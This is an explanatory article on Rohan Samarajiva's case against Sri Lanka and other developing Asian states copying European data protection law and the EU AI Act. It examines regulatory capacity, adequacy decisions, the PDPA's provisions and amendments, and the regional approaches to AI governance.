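# Rohan Samarajiva on AI regulation in developing Asia and the copying of European rules

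## Who Samarajiva is and which European laws are in question

Rohan Samarajiva is a former telecommunications regulator in Sri Lanka and the founding chair of LIRNEasia, a think tank that works on digital policy and infrastructure across emerging Asia. He argues that a law should suit local conditions and the state that must enforce it, and he has criticised the copying of European data protection law, partly because of its effect on artificial intelligence (AI). *Implications of data protection bill for individuals, businesses and innovation* (2021), a summary LIRNEasia posted of one of his columns, describes the best law as the one "most appropriate for the local conditions", which need not be the technically optimal one.

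The two European Union laws in question are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data and has applied since May 2018, and the EU AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

### Samarajiva and LIRNEasia

Samarajiva began teaching communication and public policy at Ohio State University in 1987. In January 1998, the university's *Professor Takes Telecommunications Post in Sri Lanka* (1998) announced that he would spend the next 18 months as Sri Lanka's director general of telecommunications. He has therefore run a national regulator in a developing country, the kind of body his argument is mostly about.

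Samarajiva then led a team responsible for infrastructure reforms at the Ministry for Economic Reform, Science and Technology from 2002 to 2004, according to LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajiva, PhD*. He also helped design e-Sri Lanka, an 83-million-dollar programme to spread information technology through government and the economy. The ICT Agency, the government's top body for information and communication technology, carried out the programme. Samarajiva was a founding director of the agency (2003-05) and returned to chair it in 2018-19. Drafting of Sri Lanka's data protection bill began in January 2019, he recalls in the full version of his column in the Daily FT, a Sri Lankan business newspaper.

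He has also worked outside Sri Lanka. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rohan Samarajiva* lists work as a policy adviser to Bangladesh's telecommunications ministry from 2006 to 2009, and research on using big data for the public good. From 2015 he sat on the privacy advisory group of UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data innovation initiative, and then on the group's successor, which advised on the governance of both data and AI. This experience has not made him optimistic about government technology. In a column listed on Views Bangladesh's *Rohan Samarajiva*, he writes that governments have been trying to digitalise for over two decades "with meager returns", a period long enough to include e-Sri Lanka.

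LIRNEasia, which dates from 2004, does research on telecommunications, data and infrastructure and tries to get the results into policy. Samarajiva was its chief executive for the first eight years and remains its chair. Helani Galpaya is now chief executive. The Datasphere Initiative, which keeps a directory of organisations that work on data, gives LIRNEasia's aim as inclusive economic development in the Asia Pacific through better access to knowledge, information and technology. At a typical event, a forum in Bangkok in August 2025, LIRNEasia and its partners brought together officials, academics and companies to discuss how Thailand should govern data.

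The funder that recurs in LIRNEasia's records is the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian government-owned corporation. IDRC paid for the Bangkok forum and, as LIRNEasia reported in 2025, has supported several of the think tank's main projects. A 2009 post in LIRNEasia's *IDRC Archives* traces the relationship to a 2003 meeting at Harvard, which led to funding for organisations "that seek to remove policy and regulatory barriers to the use of ICTs". In 2005, according to LIRNEasia's *International Development Research Centre Archives*, IDRC and a World Bank programme sponsored a workshop titled "Pro-Poor, Pro-Market". An organisation that seeks to remove regulatory barriers will tend to look for useful activity that a new law might block. That gives readers of Samarajiva a reason to check LIRNEasia's claims about a law's drawbacks with some care, though it doesn't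 make them wrong.

### How a GDPR-type law works

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A bank that keeps records on its customers is a controller. A company that the bank hires to run its call centre is a processor, because it handles those records on the bank's instructions. The controller needs a legal ground for each use of the data, such as the customer's consent or the need to carry out a contract. It must state its purposes in advance and keep later uses compatible with them, a rule called purpose specification. It must also keep the data secure and be able to show that it has done all this, which in practice means a lot of paperwork.

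People have the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected, object to some uses and, in certain cases, have the data deleted. They also have some protection when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing them a loan.

Each EU member state must have at least one supervisory authority to enforce these rights. The authority must be independent of the government and can investigate complaints, order an organisation to stop using data, and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rest of such a law costs the treasury little, but the authority needs a budget, lawyers and technical staff every year. It also needs enough independence to act against ministries, which are often among the largest holders of personal data in the country.

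The GDPR also restricts the export of personal data, which is how it affects countries outside Europe. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, has made an adequacy decision for a country, personal data can move there as freely as within the EU. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo 2026) describes the test as whether the country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out four steps: the Commission proposes a decision, the board of European data protection authorities gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts the decision.

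The Commission looks at more than the wording of a statute. LexisNexis' *Commission adopts adequacy decision on Brazil’s data protection regime* reports that when the Commission approved Brazil in January 2026, its findings covered enforceable rights, effective oversight by an independent authority, and safeguards on the state's own access to data. A country that copied the GDPR word for word but left its authority without staff would have trouble showing effective oversight. Approval is also not permanent, because the Commission reviews its decisions every four years, according to Duball in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*.

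### Why outsourcing firms want an adequacy decision

Business process outsourcing means hiring another company, often abroad, to do routine work such as payroll, insurance claims or customer service. Nearly all of that work involves personal data. If a German insurer sends claims to Colombo, it exports its customers' records, and without an adequacy decision it needs another legal basis to do so.

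India has no adequacy decision. Legiscope's *India-EU Data Transfers* explains that European clients and Indian suppliers therefore generally rely on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance, and an assessment of the transfer's risks, including the risk that the Indian government gains access to the data. The law firm CMS, writing about Brazil, expects adequacy to cut compliance costs and give companies more legal certainty. Lower compliance costs are an advantage for suppliers that compete on price.

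Samarajiva regards this commercial interest as a main reason for the spread of GDPR-type law. In The Wire, an Indian news site, he wrote that many private firms, especially outsourcing firms, had lobbied for it in order to pass the adequacy test. After Sri Lanka's law passed, he wrote more strongly in the Daily FT's *Personal Data Protection Act passed* that the firms had "successfully lobbied". However, he slightly overstates what they stood to gain. His earlier Daily FT column describes adequacy as a certification that a country must obtain before its enterprises may work with data from the EU. The Indian case shows that they may do so without it, at a higher cost and with more legal work.

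The reward has also been hard to get. Japan has had an adequacy decision since 2019 and South Korea since 2021, but the European Commission's *Data protection adequacy for non-EU countries* lists no South or Southeast Asian state. Brazil also has a decision, so they are not limited to richer countries. In November 2026, McGrath and Kassait (2026) reported in a *Joint press statement* that the EU and Kenya had made progress towards a mutual arrangement, which would be the first of its kind with an African country.

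### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is closer to product safety law than to data protection law. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, based on what each system is for and how much harm it could do in that use. Most systems fall into the lowest level and face no new duties.

The Act prohibits uses at the highest level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and, most recently, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

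High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, in some cases by an outside body that a national authority has designated.

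Transparency duties apply to certain other systems. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and developers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter because nobody can predict all their uses. Their developers must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, while national authorities handle most of the enforcement for other AI systems.

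The Act covers providers who place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are established (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A software firm in Dhaka with European customers must therefore make its own product comply. The Act has no counterpart to the adequacy decision, so the firm gains no exemption if Bangladesh passes a similar law.

The timetable changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses on the Annex III list the delay is 16 months, and for AI in regulated products it is a year. The transparency rules kept their original date, as the law firm Cobalt points out, although generative systems already on the market got four extra months to start marking their output. In August, as Buza and Vaithyanathan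 (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, record, the AI Office also gained its powers of enforcement over general-purpose models. With the amendments, the dates are these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement over general-purpose models |
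| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of output by generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

By December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk rules, which require the most of companies and national authorities, do not.

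### Copying a law and enforcing it

A legal transplant is a law that one country adopts from another country or region, with or without changes. Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022 (PDPA) is an example. The law firm WilmerHale's *Sri Lanka Becomes the First South Asian Country To Pass Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* (2022) identifies the GDPR as its model. The drafters did make changes. The International Trade Centre, an agency that helps small businesses in developing countries to trade, describes in its *Case study* how it advised the ministry on following international practice while fitting the law to local circumstances. Samarajiva's dispute with the drafters is in large part about whether they changed enough.

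The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe through the pull of the EU's market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two forms. In the *de jure* form, other governments use EU law as a template, as Brazil did with its 2020 data protection law. In the *de facto* form, companies adopt the EU standard everywhere, without any action by other parliaments, because running separate versions of a product would cost more. Citizens of a small country may therefore get some of the benefit of a European rule from global companies before their own government has passed a law.

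Regulatory capacity is the money, skilled staff, legal powers and independence that a state needs to enforce a rule. Even rich countries can run short of it. The Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities required of member states. The standards explain in practical terms how developers can comply. The European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The first standard appeared in October 2026. With the extra time, Europe's authorities may well be ready by 2027. A government that copies the Act must also build those institutions, usually with fewer specialists to hire and less money to pay them.

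Should a South or Southeast Asian state with a small regulator enact rules of this kind? Samarajiva's most detailed answer concerns data protection law.

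## His case against copying European data protection law

Samarajiva makes this case in most detail in an article in The Wire about Sri Lanka's data protection bill. The article is undated, but he must have written it between 25 November 2021, when the government issued the bill, and 9 March 2022, when Parliament passed it. He probably wrote it in December 2021. The Daily FT ran his longer version on 7 December, and a third version had appeared in Bangladesh by 13 December, according to LIRNEasia's *An assessment of Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Bill* (2021). His section numbers refer to the bill, and Parliament has since rewritten some of the provisions he criticised.

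He argues that Sri Lanka can't afford to enforce a law of this kind, and that the law would hold back AI even if the country could.

### The capacity argument

The argument about enforcement has four steps:

1. Even European data protection authorities are short of money and technical staff. Samarajiva cites a New York Times report that all but three of them (Germany's, Italy's and the UK's) had annual budgets below 25 million euros.
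2. An efficient authority needs at least 25 million euros a year.
3. Sri Lanka and India are unlikely to give their authorities even a fifth of that, and government-wide rules may prevent them from paying the right salaries.
4. An underfunded regulator will do little more than tick boxes so that the country passes the EU's adequacy test, and may not achieve even that.

This is why he prefers a law that suits local conditions.

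The 25 million euro figure is the weakest part of his argument. According to the newspaper's figure, most European authorities spent less than that, which is no evidence that any of them needed so much. Germany has more than 80 million people and Malta about half a million, so their authorities can hardly need the same budget, and a lawyer in Colombo costs far less than one in Paris. In March 2022, again in the Daily FT, Samarajiva lowered his estimate to about 10 million dollars, also citing the planned first-year budget of California's new privacy agency.

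In The Wire, Samarajiva converts 25 million euros to "over Rs 25 crore", or 250 million Indian rupees, but the sum was then worth more than two billion. His Daily FT version gives over five billion Sri Lankan rupees, which is about right.

The argument does not depend on the benchmark, because it only requires that the authority will have too little money for its job. Supporters of data protection laws report the same problem. *Why Data Protection Matters for Development*, published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, finds early evidence that many countries with such laws enforce them weakly and that regulators lack independence. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Center said that most authorities in low- and middle-income countries were short of funds and struggled to attract experts.

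As a remedy, the same participants proposed concentrating on the sectors and uses of data with the greatest risk and value. A small authority could investigate banks, phone companies and ministries and leave most other organisations alone. Samarajiva himself expects large controllers to be easy to find, so an underfunded regulator may achieve more than he predicts.

His argument about staff shortages is also incomplete, because a shortage would weaken any law that depends on a regulator, whether or not it came from Europe. To argue against the GDPR in particular, he has to show that the European model requires more of a regulator, or of the businesses it supervises, than a workable alternative would. Most of his evidence for that concerns registration and small firms.

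### Registration and the cake supplier

Samarajiva writes that the European model requires every organisation within its scope to register and renew its registration, usually for a fee. Many small organisations never register, and authorities rarely have the staff to pursue them. Global companies can refuse outright. Nepal tried to register them, he writes, "and was ignored". He therefore praises Sri Lanka's drafters for leaving registration out of the bill, which he regards as a creative adaptation of the European model.

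In fact the drafters were following Europe. The 1995 directive required general notification, but the GDPR, which replaced it, abolished the requirement because it imposed administrative and financial burdens without always improving protection (Recital 89). Some countries, including the UK, still charge controllers a fee, but a country that copied the GDPR in 2021 would not have copied a general duty to register.

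Dropping registration doesn't solve the problem of global companies either. Samarajiva points out that Google, which tracks the movements of millions of Sri Lankans for its maps, would arguably be a controller under the bill, and that the bill leaves open how the regulator could enforce anything against it. The penalties suggest he is right to worry. The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* (2022) lets the authority fine a controller up to ten million rupees (about 40,000 dollars at the exchange rate in his March 2022 column) each time it disobeys a directive, with larger fines for repeat offenders.

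His best-known example is a cake supplier who must appoint a qualified data protection officer because she keeps customers' birthdays, addresses and preferences in a spreadsheet. She would not need one under Article 37 of the GDPR, which requires officers only for public authorities and organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people, or processing sensitive data, on a large scale.

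The Government of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Bill* (2021) was a little broader. Section 20 also covered core activities that create "a risk of harm" to people's rights, with no minimum scale. The bill treated any data about a child as sensitive, which would include birthdays. But a cake supplier's core activity is selling cakes, and only a perverse reading would cover her. Parliament kept the wording in the PDPA and narrowed it in 2025.

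Section 12 of the Act would have been a better example. It requires every controller, large or small, to run a "data protection management programme" with catalogued records, internal oversight, periodic updates and a way to handle complaints. The programme may vary with the scale and sensitivity of the processing, but the cake supplier is not exempt. Echelon, a Sri Lankan business magazine, describes the programme as one of the Act's adaptations to local conditions, since the GDPR does not contain it. If so, the adaptation made the Act more burdensome for small firms than the GDPR.

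### Why he expects the law to hold back AI

The second argument starts from how machine learning works. To make software that tells cats from dogs, a programmer now trains it on a large number of labelled pictures instead of writing rules. Developers of such systems need a lot of data, and often want to use it for a purpose nobody had in mind when collecting it.

Purpose specification gets in the way of outside research on company data. A phone company can write "improvement of services" into its customer contracts to cover most of what its own staff will do with the data, but it can't list research ideas that outsiders haven't had yet. Samarajiva expects companies to close their data to everyone except their own employees and contractors. The law would then strengthen the large firms it is meant to restrain, because a start-up or a university has no comparable data of its own.

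LIRNEasia has a direct interest in this because it has used call records to map poverty and to trace how residential parts of Colombo were turning into business districts. The records were pseudonymised, meaning that codes replaced the details that identify a customer. In the Daily FT, Samarajiva asks whether researchers will still be able to get such data.

Section 6(2) of the bill, which Parliament enacted unchanged, largely meets his objection. It treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller keeps the data secure, for instance by pseudonymising them. LIRNEasia's phone studies are close to what this exception was written for. Samarajiva replies that purpose specification "reduces the scope of the exceptions", but legally section 6(2) is an exception to the purpose rule and so limits it.

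His argument is stronger for commercial AI. The Act does not define scientific research, so a start-up that wants to train a product on a phone company's records cannot be sure that its work counts. The phone company has nothing to gain from taking the legal risk, and its lawyers will probably advise it to refuse. But it might have refused anyway, because companies also guard valuable data for commercial reasons.

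His argument about consent is less convincing, because he treats informed consent as a core requirement of the bill, while Schedule I makes it only one of six legal grounds for processing data. A controller may also rely on a contract, a legal obligation, an emergency, a public task or its own legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people concerned override them. He is right that hardly anyone reads what they agree to, and that consent makes little sense for data generated as a by-product, such as the location records a phone network needs to bill its customers.

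### Section 18 and explanations

Samarajiva also objects that section 18 imports a requirement that AI systems be explainable. He borrows the objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who asks why people should demand more explanation from machines than from themselves. For example, a woman can't explain step by step how she recognizes her husband in a photograph.

Section 18 contains no such requirement. It lets a person ask a controller to review a decision that a machine made alone, if the decision has an "irreversible and continuous impact" on that person's legal rights. The duty to explain is in Schedule V, which requires the controller to provide "reasonably meaningful information about the logic involved", much less than a step-by-step account.

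The photograph is also a poor comparison because recognising a face does not involve making a decision about anyone. A customer refused a loan by a bank manager can reasonably ask why, and the manager's inability to explain how he recognises his wife does not excuse him from answering.

His own example in the Daily FT is more useful. An employer receives 300 applications for one job. A rejected applicant may have a right to a review if software alone draws up the shortlist, but not if junior staff do it or software does it with some human involvement, even though the software is arguably more objective. This does look arbitrary, and an employer could escape the duty to review by having a clerk approve the list. The example also suggests that the burden on AI companies would be light, because the section exempts decisions based on consent and those necessary for a contract, and a single rejected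 application would rarely have an irreversible and continuous impact on anyone's legal rights.

### Cloud services and lobbying

Section 26 of the bill required public bodies to process personal data only in Sri Lanka, unless the authority had approved that category of data and the minister had found the destination country adequate. These bodies included companies in which the state directly held at least half the shares. Samarajiva concluded that SriLankan Airlines and the state gas company could not use Amazon's or Google's cloud services and would have to rely on a few local data centres, which offered worse value and, without foreign competition, had little reason to improve.

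Samarajiva's objection to requiring public bodies to keep personal data in Sri Lanka was probably his strongest practical one, and the government eventually accepted most of it. But it fails as an argument against copying Europe, because the GDPR has no such rule. Sri Lanka's drafters departed from the European text by adding one, which made the law worse.

He gives a political explanation for the bill's faults, writing that the outsourcing firms had lobbyists and the AI companies that did not yet exist had none. The outsourcing industry did have some standing, since the Act names it among the sectors from which the president may choose the authority's board. But banks and government agencies also had reasons to want the law. *Data Protection Legislation*, from Sri Lanka's ICT Agency, traces the law to the Central Bank and lists seven rounds of consultation on the first draft. The Daily Mirror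 (2021) reported that the drafting committee also considered guidelines from the OECD, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the Council of Europe.

The drafters heard the case for AI but kept purpose specification. LIRNEasia sent comments on the draft framework in July 2019. According to LIRNEasia's *Data Protection in an Interconnected World* (2021), Samarajiva chaired a round table in June 2021 whose panel included Jayantha Fernando, the head of the drafting committee, and a privacy executive from Facebook.

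### Does data law explain Europe's lag in AI?

Samarajiva cites Europe as evidence that such rules do harm. He writes that most AI breakthroughs come from China and North America, and that Europe lags despite its trained data scientists because they lack access to data.

He offers no evidence for the cause, and other causes are at least as plausible. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in London while EU data protection law applied there. Neither system needed personal data, but both needed a great deal of computing power, which DeepMind's American owner, Google, provided. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which has purpose and consent rules much like the GDPR's, took effect in November 2021, and Chinese companies have since built some of the world's strongest models.

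A lack of money and chips would stop a Sri Lankan company from training a large model long before section 6 did. Data rules may well matter more in medicine, credit or advertising, where the useful data are about people.

### The case for the law

Samarajiva acknowledges that people need protection. He writes about extortion with stolen passwords and card details, leaked medical records, and companies that hide a breach to save their reputation. Defenders of the PDPA give these harms more weight than he does. The Act gives people much the same rights as the GDPR, and they can appeal to the authority, which can order compensation. The state's own use of personal data is another reason to have such rights. ICTA argued that contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic and the government's planned digital identity scheme had made the bill more important.

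The economic defence is that people will use digital services they trust, and that companies will invest where they know the rules. The Center for Global Development makes the argument about trust only "in theory", and on condition that governments fit the law to local realities and enforce it. Samarajiva would agree with the condition. Even an imperfect statute gives a company a better idea of whether it can legally put patients' records to a new use than it would have with no statute, which partly offsets the obstacles he describes. As for trade, Sri Lanka still has no adequacy decision from the EU.

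### What has happened since 2022

Parliament amended the bill before passing it, and again in the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* (2025). On the points he raised, the law changed as follows:

| Subject | Bill, 2021 | PDPA, 2022 | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions (s. 18) | Review if a decision affects rights under a written law | Same | Also covers constitutional rights; reply within one month, or three at most |
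| Data protection officer (s. 20) | Public bodies; firms whose core work involves monitoring, sensitive data or risk of harm | Same | Public corporations no longer covered automatically; the authority defines which risks count |
| Public bodies' data abroad (s. 26) | Approved categories only, in countries the minister finds adequate | Same, but state-owned companies no longer covered | Allowed with safeguards, except for categories the minister prescribes |
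| Private firms' data abroad (s. 26) | Adequate country or binding safeguards | Further exceptions, such as consent or a contract | Safeguards or exceptions; no adequacy decisions |
| Regulator | An existing state body that the minister designates | A separate authority with its own fund and a board the president appoints | Sees impact assessments only on request |

In March 2022 Samarajiva called the late changes "commendable" but still concluded that the law did not suit local conditions. The 2025 amendment moved further toward his position on cloud services. Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka nods Personal Data Protection Act amendments* reports that Hans Wijayasuriya, the president's chief adviser on the digital economy, said organisations could now choose between local and public cloud services based on how sensitive the data were. But Parliament widened the section on automated decisions,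 which Samarajiva had wanted it to reconsider. The Data Protection Authority's *Personal Data Protection Circular* (2026) explains that this section, section 18, now covers decisions that affect the right to equality and non-discrimination.

Enforcement has gone much as he feared. The part of the Act that creates the authority took effect in July 2023, and a board followed in August. Most other duties were due to start on 18 March 2025, but the government withdrew that date four days beforehand (Ministry of Digital Economy, *Cabinet nod for Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill to be presented*). The authority's secretariat had only just acquired a director general, Dimuth Atapattu, when Fernando (2026) reported on it in March 2026. Parliament had extended the deadline for the authority's first rules to July 2026, but in August the authority still described its rules on reporting data breaches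 as drafts.

Some of the delay led to a better law, so lack of capacity can't explain all of it. The authority's circular gives neither a budget nor a number of staff, so Samarajiva's prediction about funding remains unconfirmed. Critics who want stronger protection also worry about funding. In an open letter in the Daily FT, *Withdraw DPA (amendment) Bill placed on Gazette in March*, they warned that because the president appoints the board, a government could deliberately deny the authority resources.

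The prediction about AI is untested because the purpose rule does not yet bind anyone. The Government of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026), which the president signed in July, brings the duties of controllers and processors into force on 1 January 2027. It omits the part on individual rights, which includes section 18, and the part on penalties. Unless a further order brings those parts into force by that date, the authority will be unable to fine Sri Lankan companies that ignore their new duties.

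## Whether the case applies to the EU AI Act

Samarajiva does not seem to have taken a public position on the EU AI Act or on AI legislation generally. His columns from 2025 and 2026 in LIRNEasia's *In the Media* are about telecom networks after a natural disaster, data centres, and the personal data the state holds. Any application of his case to the Act is therefore an inference from what he wrote about data protection, and he might not accept all of it.

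*Why data centres?* (Daily FT, 2026) gives some idea of how Samarajiva would approach the question. In this column, he asks whether a plan to spend 500 million rupees on making Sri Lanka a data centre hub is feasible and what the economy would get for the money. He adds that the answer will differ between India and a small economy like Sri Lanka's. Applied to the AI Act, his questions would be what enforcement costs, who would do it, and what people would gain.

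### What the Act requires of a state

Each EU member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. The market surveillance authority checks systems that are already on sale or in use. It can demand a developer's documentation and, in some cases, the training data and source code, and it can order a system off the market. The notifying authority approves and monitors the outside bodies, usually certification companies, that assess some high-risk systems before sale. A country that copied this part would also need such companies or would have to accept foreign certificates.

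Article 70 requires these authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Samarajiva's point about public salaries applies most directly here, because people with those skills can earn far more elsewhere.

Technical standards are easier to obtain, because Sri Lanka could adopt the European ones once they are finished instead of writing its own.

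The rules on general-purpose models are the hardest part of the Act to copy. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises the models' developers on behalf of all 27 countries, so Malta doesn't need its own experts on large language models. Sri Lanka would need its own, and OpenAI or Google might ignore the country anyway, as Samarajiva says global companies ignored Nepal.

Samarajiva's premise that Europe's regulators are short of resources seems to hold for the AI Act too. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, nine countries had designated both required kinds of authority, 12 had partly done so and six had designated none.

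By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the member states did comply. The larger number probably includes many existing regulators, such as those for machinery or medical devices, that now have AI among their duties. But naming an authority is easy, and the count doesn't show how many employ anyone who can examine a model.

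### A credit-scoring system in Sri Lanka

Suppose Sri Lanka enacted the Act word for word, and a bank in Colombo used software to score people who apply for loans. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so the system would be high-risk. The Act would then work roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests the system, documents its data and error rates, and declares that it complies. The Act lets developers of credit-scoring systems do this assessment themselves, so Sri Lanka would not need certification companies for this case.
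2. The bank assesses how the system could affect people's rights before first using it, keeps logs, and assigns trained staff to oversee it.
3. An applicant whom the bank refuses can ask for an explanation and complain to the market surveillance authority.
4. The authority investigates. For banks, this is normally the existing financial supervisor.

In Sri Lanka that supervisor would be the Central Bank, which already inspects banks and controls their licences. Its August 2023 regulations on customers' data give commercial banks, finance companies and microfinance lenders duties "substantially similar" to those in the PDPA, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Sri Lanka*.

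The investigation would still be difficult. If the complaint were that the software refuses women more often than men with the same ability to repay, an examiner would compare scores with repayment records for each group. But the bank would have repayment records only for people it lent to, not for the refused applicants who are complaining. If the complaint were about ethnicity, the bank might not have recorded applicants' ethnicity, and the examiner would have to use rough substitutes such as district or language.

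A few good statisticians could do this work. The Central Bank might struggle to keep them, but hiring them is a much smaller task than building a new authority. In this case the capacity argument is a better reason to give the job to an existing regulator than to have no law.

The Central Bank could instead ask the software's developer for a copy of the documentation that Europe requires, which would not take a new statute. The developer will have to produce that documentation by December 2027 if it also sells the software to European banks. The copy would help only a little, because a model that predicts repayment well in Germany may predict it poorly in Sri Lanka.

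Without an AI law, the applicant will have few options in 2027. From January the PDPA will require the bank to keep accurate data. Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026) explains that the bank will also have to carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing such as profiling. But the right to have an automated decision reviewed has no start date, and the Data Protection Authority will not investigate complaints or hear appeals until the relevant provisions are in force.

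### Where the AI Act differs from the GDPR

A GDPR-type law covers nearly everyone who keeps personal data for business, whereas the AI Act places few or no duties on most small firms. Samarajiva's cake supplier would have no duties for her spreadsheet, and if she added a chatbot to her website, the main requirement would be that customers know it is a chatbot. Small firms that develop high-risk products are the exception. A five-person start-up selling software to sort job applications would face most of the duties that a large company does, with some simplifications. Samarajiva says such firms have no lobbyists.

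Samarajiva's argument that data law holds back AI mostly does not apply to the AI Act. The Act does not limit data to the purposes stated when it was collected, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it would not cover LIRNEasia's studies of phone records. His explanation of why governments copy Europe doesn't apply either, because the Act offers no adequacy decision that would benefit outsourcing firms.

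A government can also copy only part of the Act, such as the prohibitions, which require neither standards nor assessment before sale. But several of them, including those on social scoring and on most live facial recognition by police, are aimed largely at the state. Enforcing them takes a court or regulator that is willing to rule against the government, so a lack of independence is a bigger obstacle than a small budget.

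Samarajiva's preference for local rules is more persuasive when applied to the Act's list of high-risk uses. In *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, a paper for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Yadav criticises the Act's "rigid categorisations". For example, the list covers software that prices life and health insurance but not crop insurance, which could matter more to a Sri Lankan rice farmer. A country that borrowed the Act's method would do well to write its own list.

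### Merl Chandana's case for soft law

Merl Chandana, who leads LIRNEasia's team on data, algorithms and policy, recommended a phased approach to AI law, starting with soft law and existing statutes, in an interview reported in *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance* (Munasinghe, 2025). He argued that AI changes faster than parliaments can legislate, that the EU had to revise its plans after generative AI appeared and still has trouble implementing them, and that Sri Lanka "currently lacks that level of regulatory capacity".

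This is close to Samarajiva's reasoning, but the two disagree about data protection law. Chandana counts the PDPA's limits on reusing personal data among its safeguards against harm from AI, while Samarajiva objects to them because they restrict AI development. Chandana also says it is "not entirely accurate" that regulation inherently stops innovation. He thinks sensible rules help businesses earn customers' trust, and he objects mainly to high compliance costs, inconsistency and unnecessary burdens on small firms.

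The existing laws he would use have limits of their own:

| Law | How Chandana would use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Its guarantee of equality would protect people against biased systems | People can bring such claims mainly against the state, so a private bank may be out of reach |
| PDPA | Accurate data, limits on reuse, review of automated decisions | The right to a review has no start date |
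| Right to Information Act | The government would disclose where it uses AI | It applies mainly to public bodies |
| Consumer Affairs Authority Act | Unjustified price discrimination by software would count as an unfair trade practice | The authority must first adopt this reading, then find the cases |

Using existing laws is faster than passing new ones, but someone still has to interpret and enforce them. Ashwini Natesan, a research fellow at LIRNEasia, gives an example in the Daily FT article *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation*. The PDPA excuses a company from notifying people about its use of their data if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Natesan thinks the regulator must explain how this exemption applies to companies that collect text from millions of web pages to train language models. This is difficult to do while the regulator is still hiring.

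Chandana accepts that Sri Lanka will have to train judges, lawyers and officials whichever route it takes. To avoid the cost of a new agency, he suggests widening the remit of an existing regulator or setting up an advisory council inside a body such as GovTech, the government's technology agency. The council could issue guidance but could not give orders to a bank. He also calls for "enforceable oversight mechanisms" in LIRNEasia's summary of the interview, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026). Guidelines can't provide those unless a statute backs them.

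### What governments in the region have done

In mid-2024 the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that Southeast Asian governments were waiting to see how other countries regulated AI. Vietnam's National Assembly then passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU Act, it sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the high-risk ones. Systems that banks were already using have until September 2027 to comply, so Vietnam may be supervising them before the EU's high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

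According to Chandana, India's government, by contrast, considered a dedicated AI law but chose guidelines, supported by a data protection act and an AI Safety Institute. It has still made binding rules on narrower problems, such as a requirement since February 2026 that online platforms label synthetic images, sound and video.

Indonesia's government spent much of 2025 drafting presidential regulations on a national AI roadmap and on AI ethics, and Bangladesh published a draft AI policy in 2024. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) count both among the countries racing to regulate AI while the necessary institutions are "still nowhere in sight".

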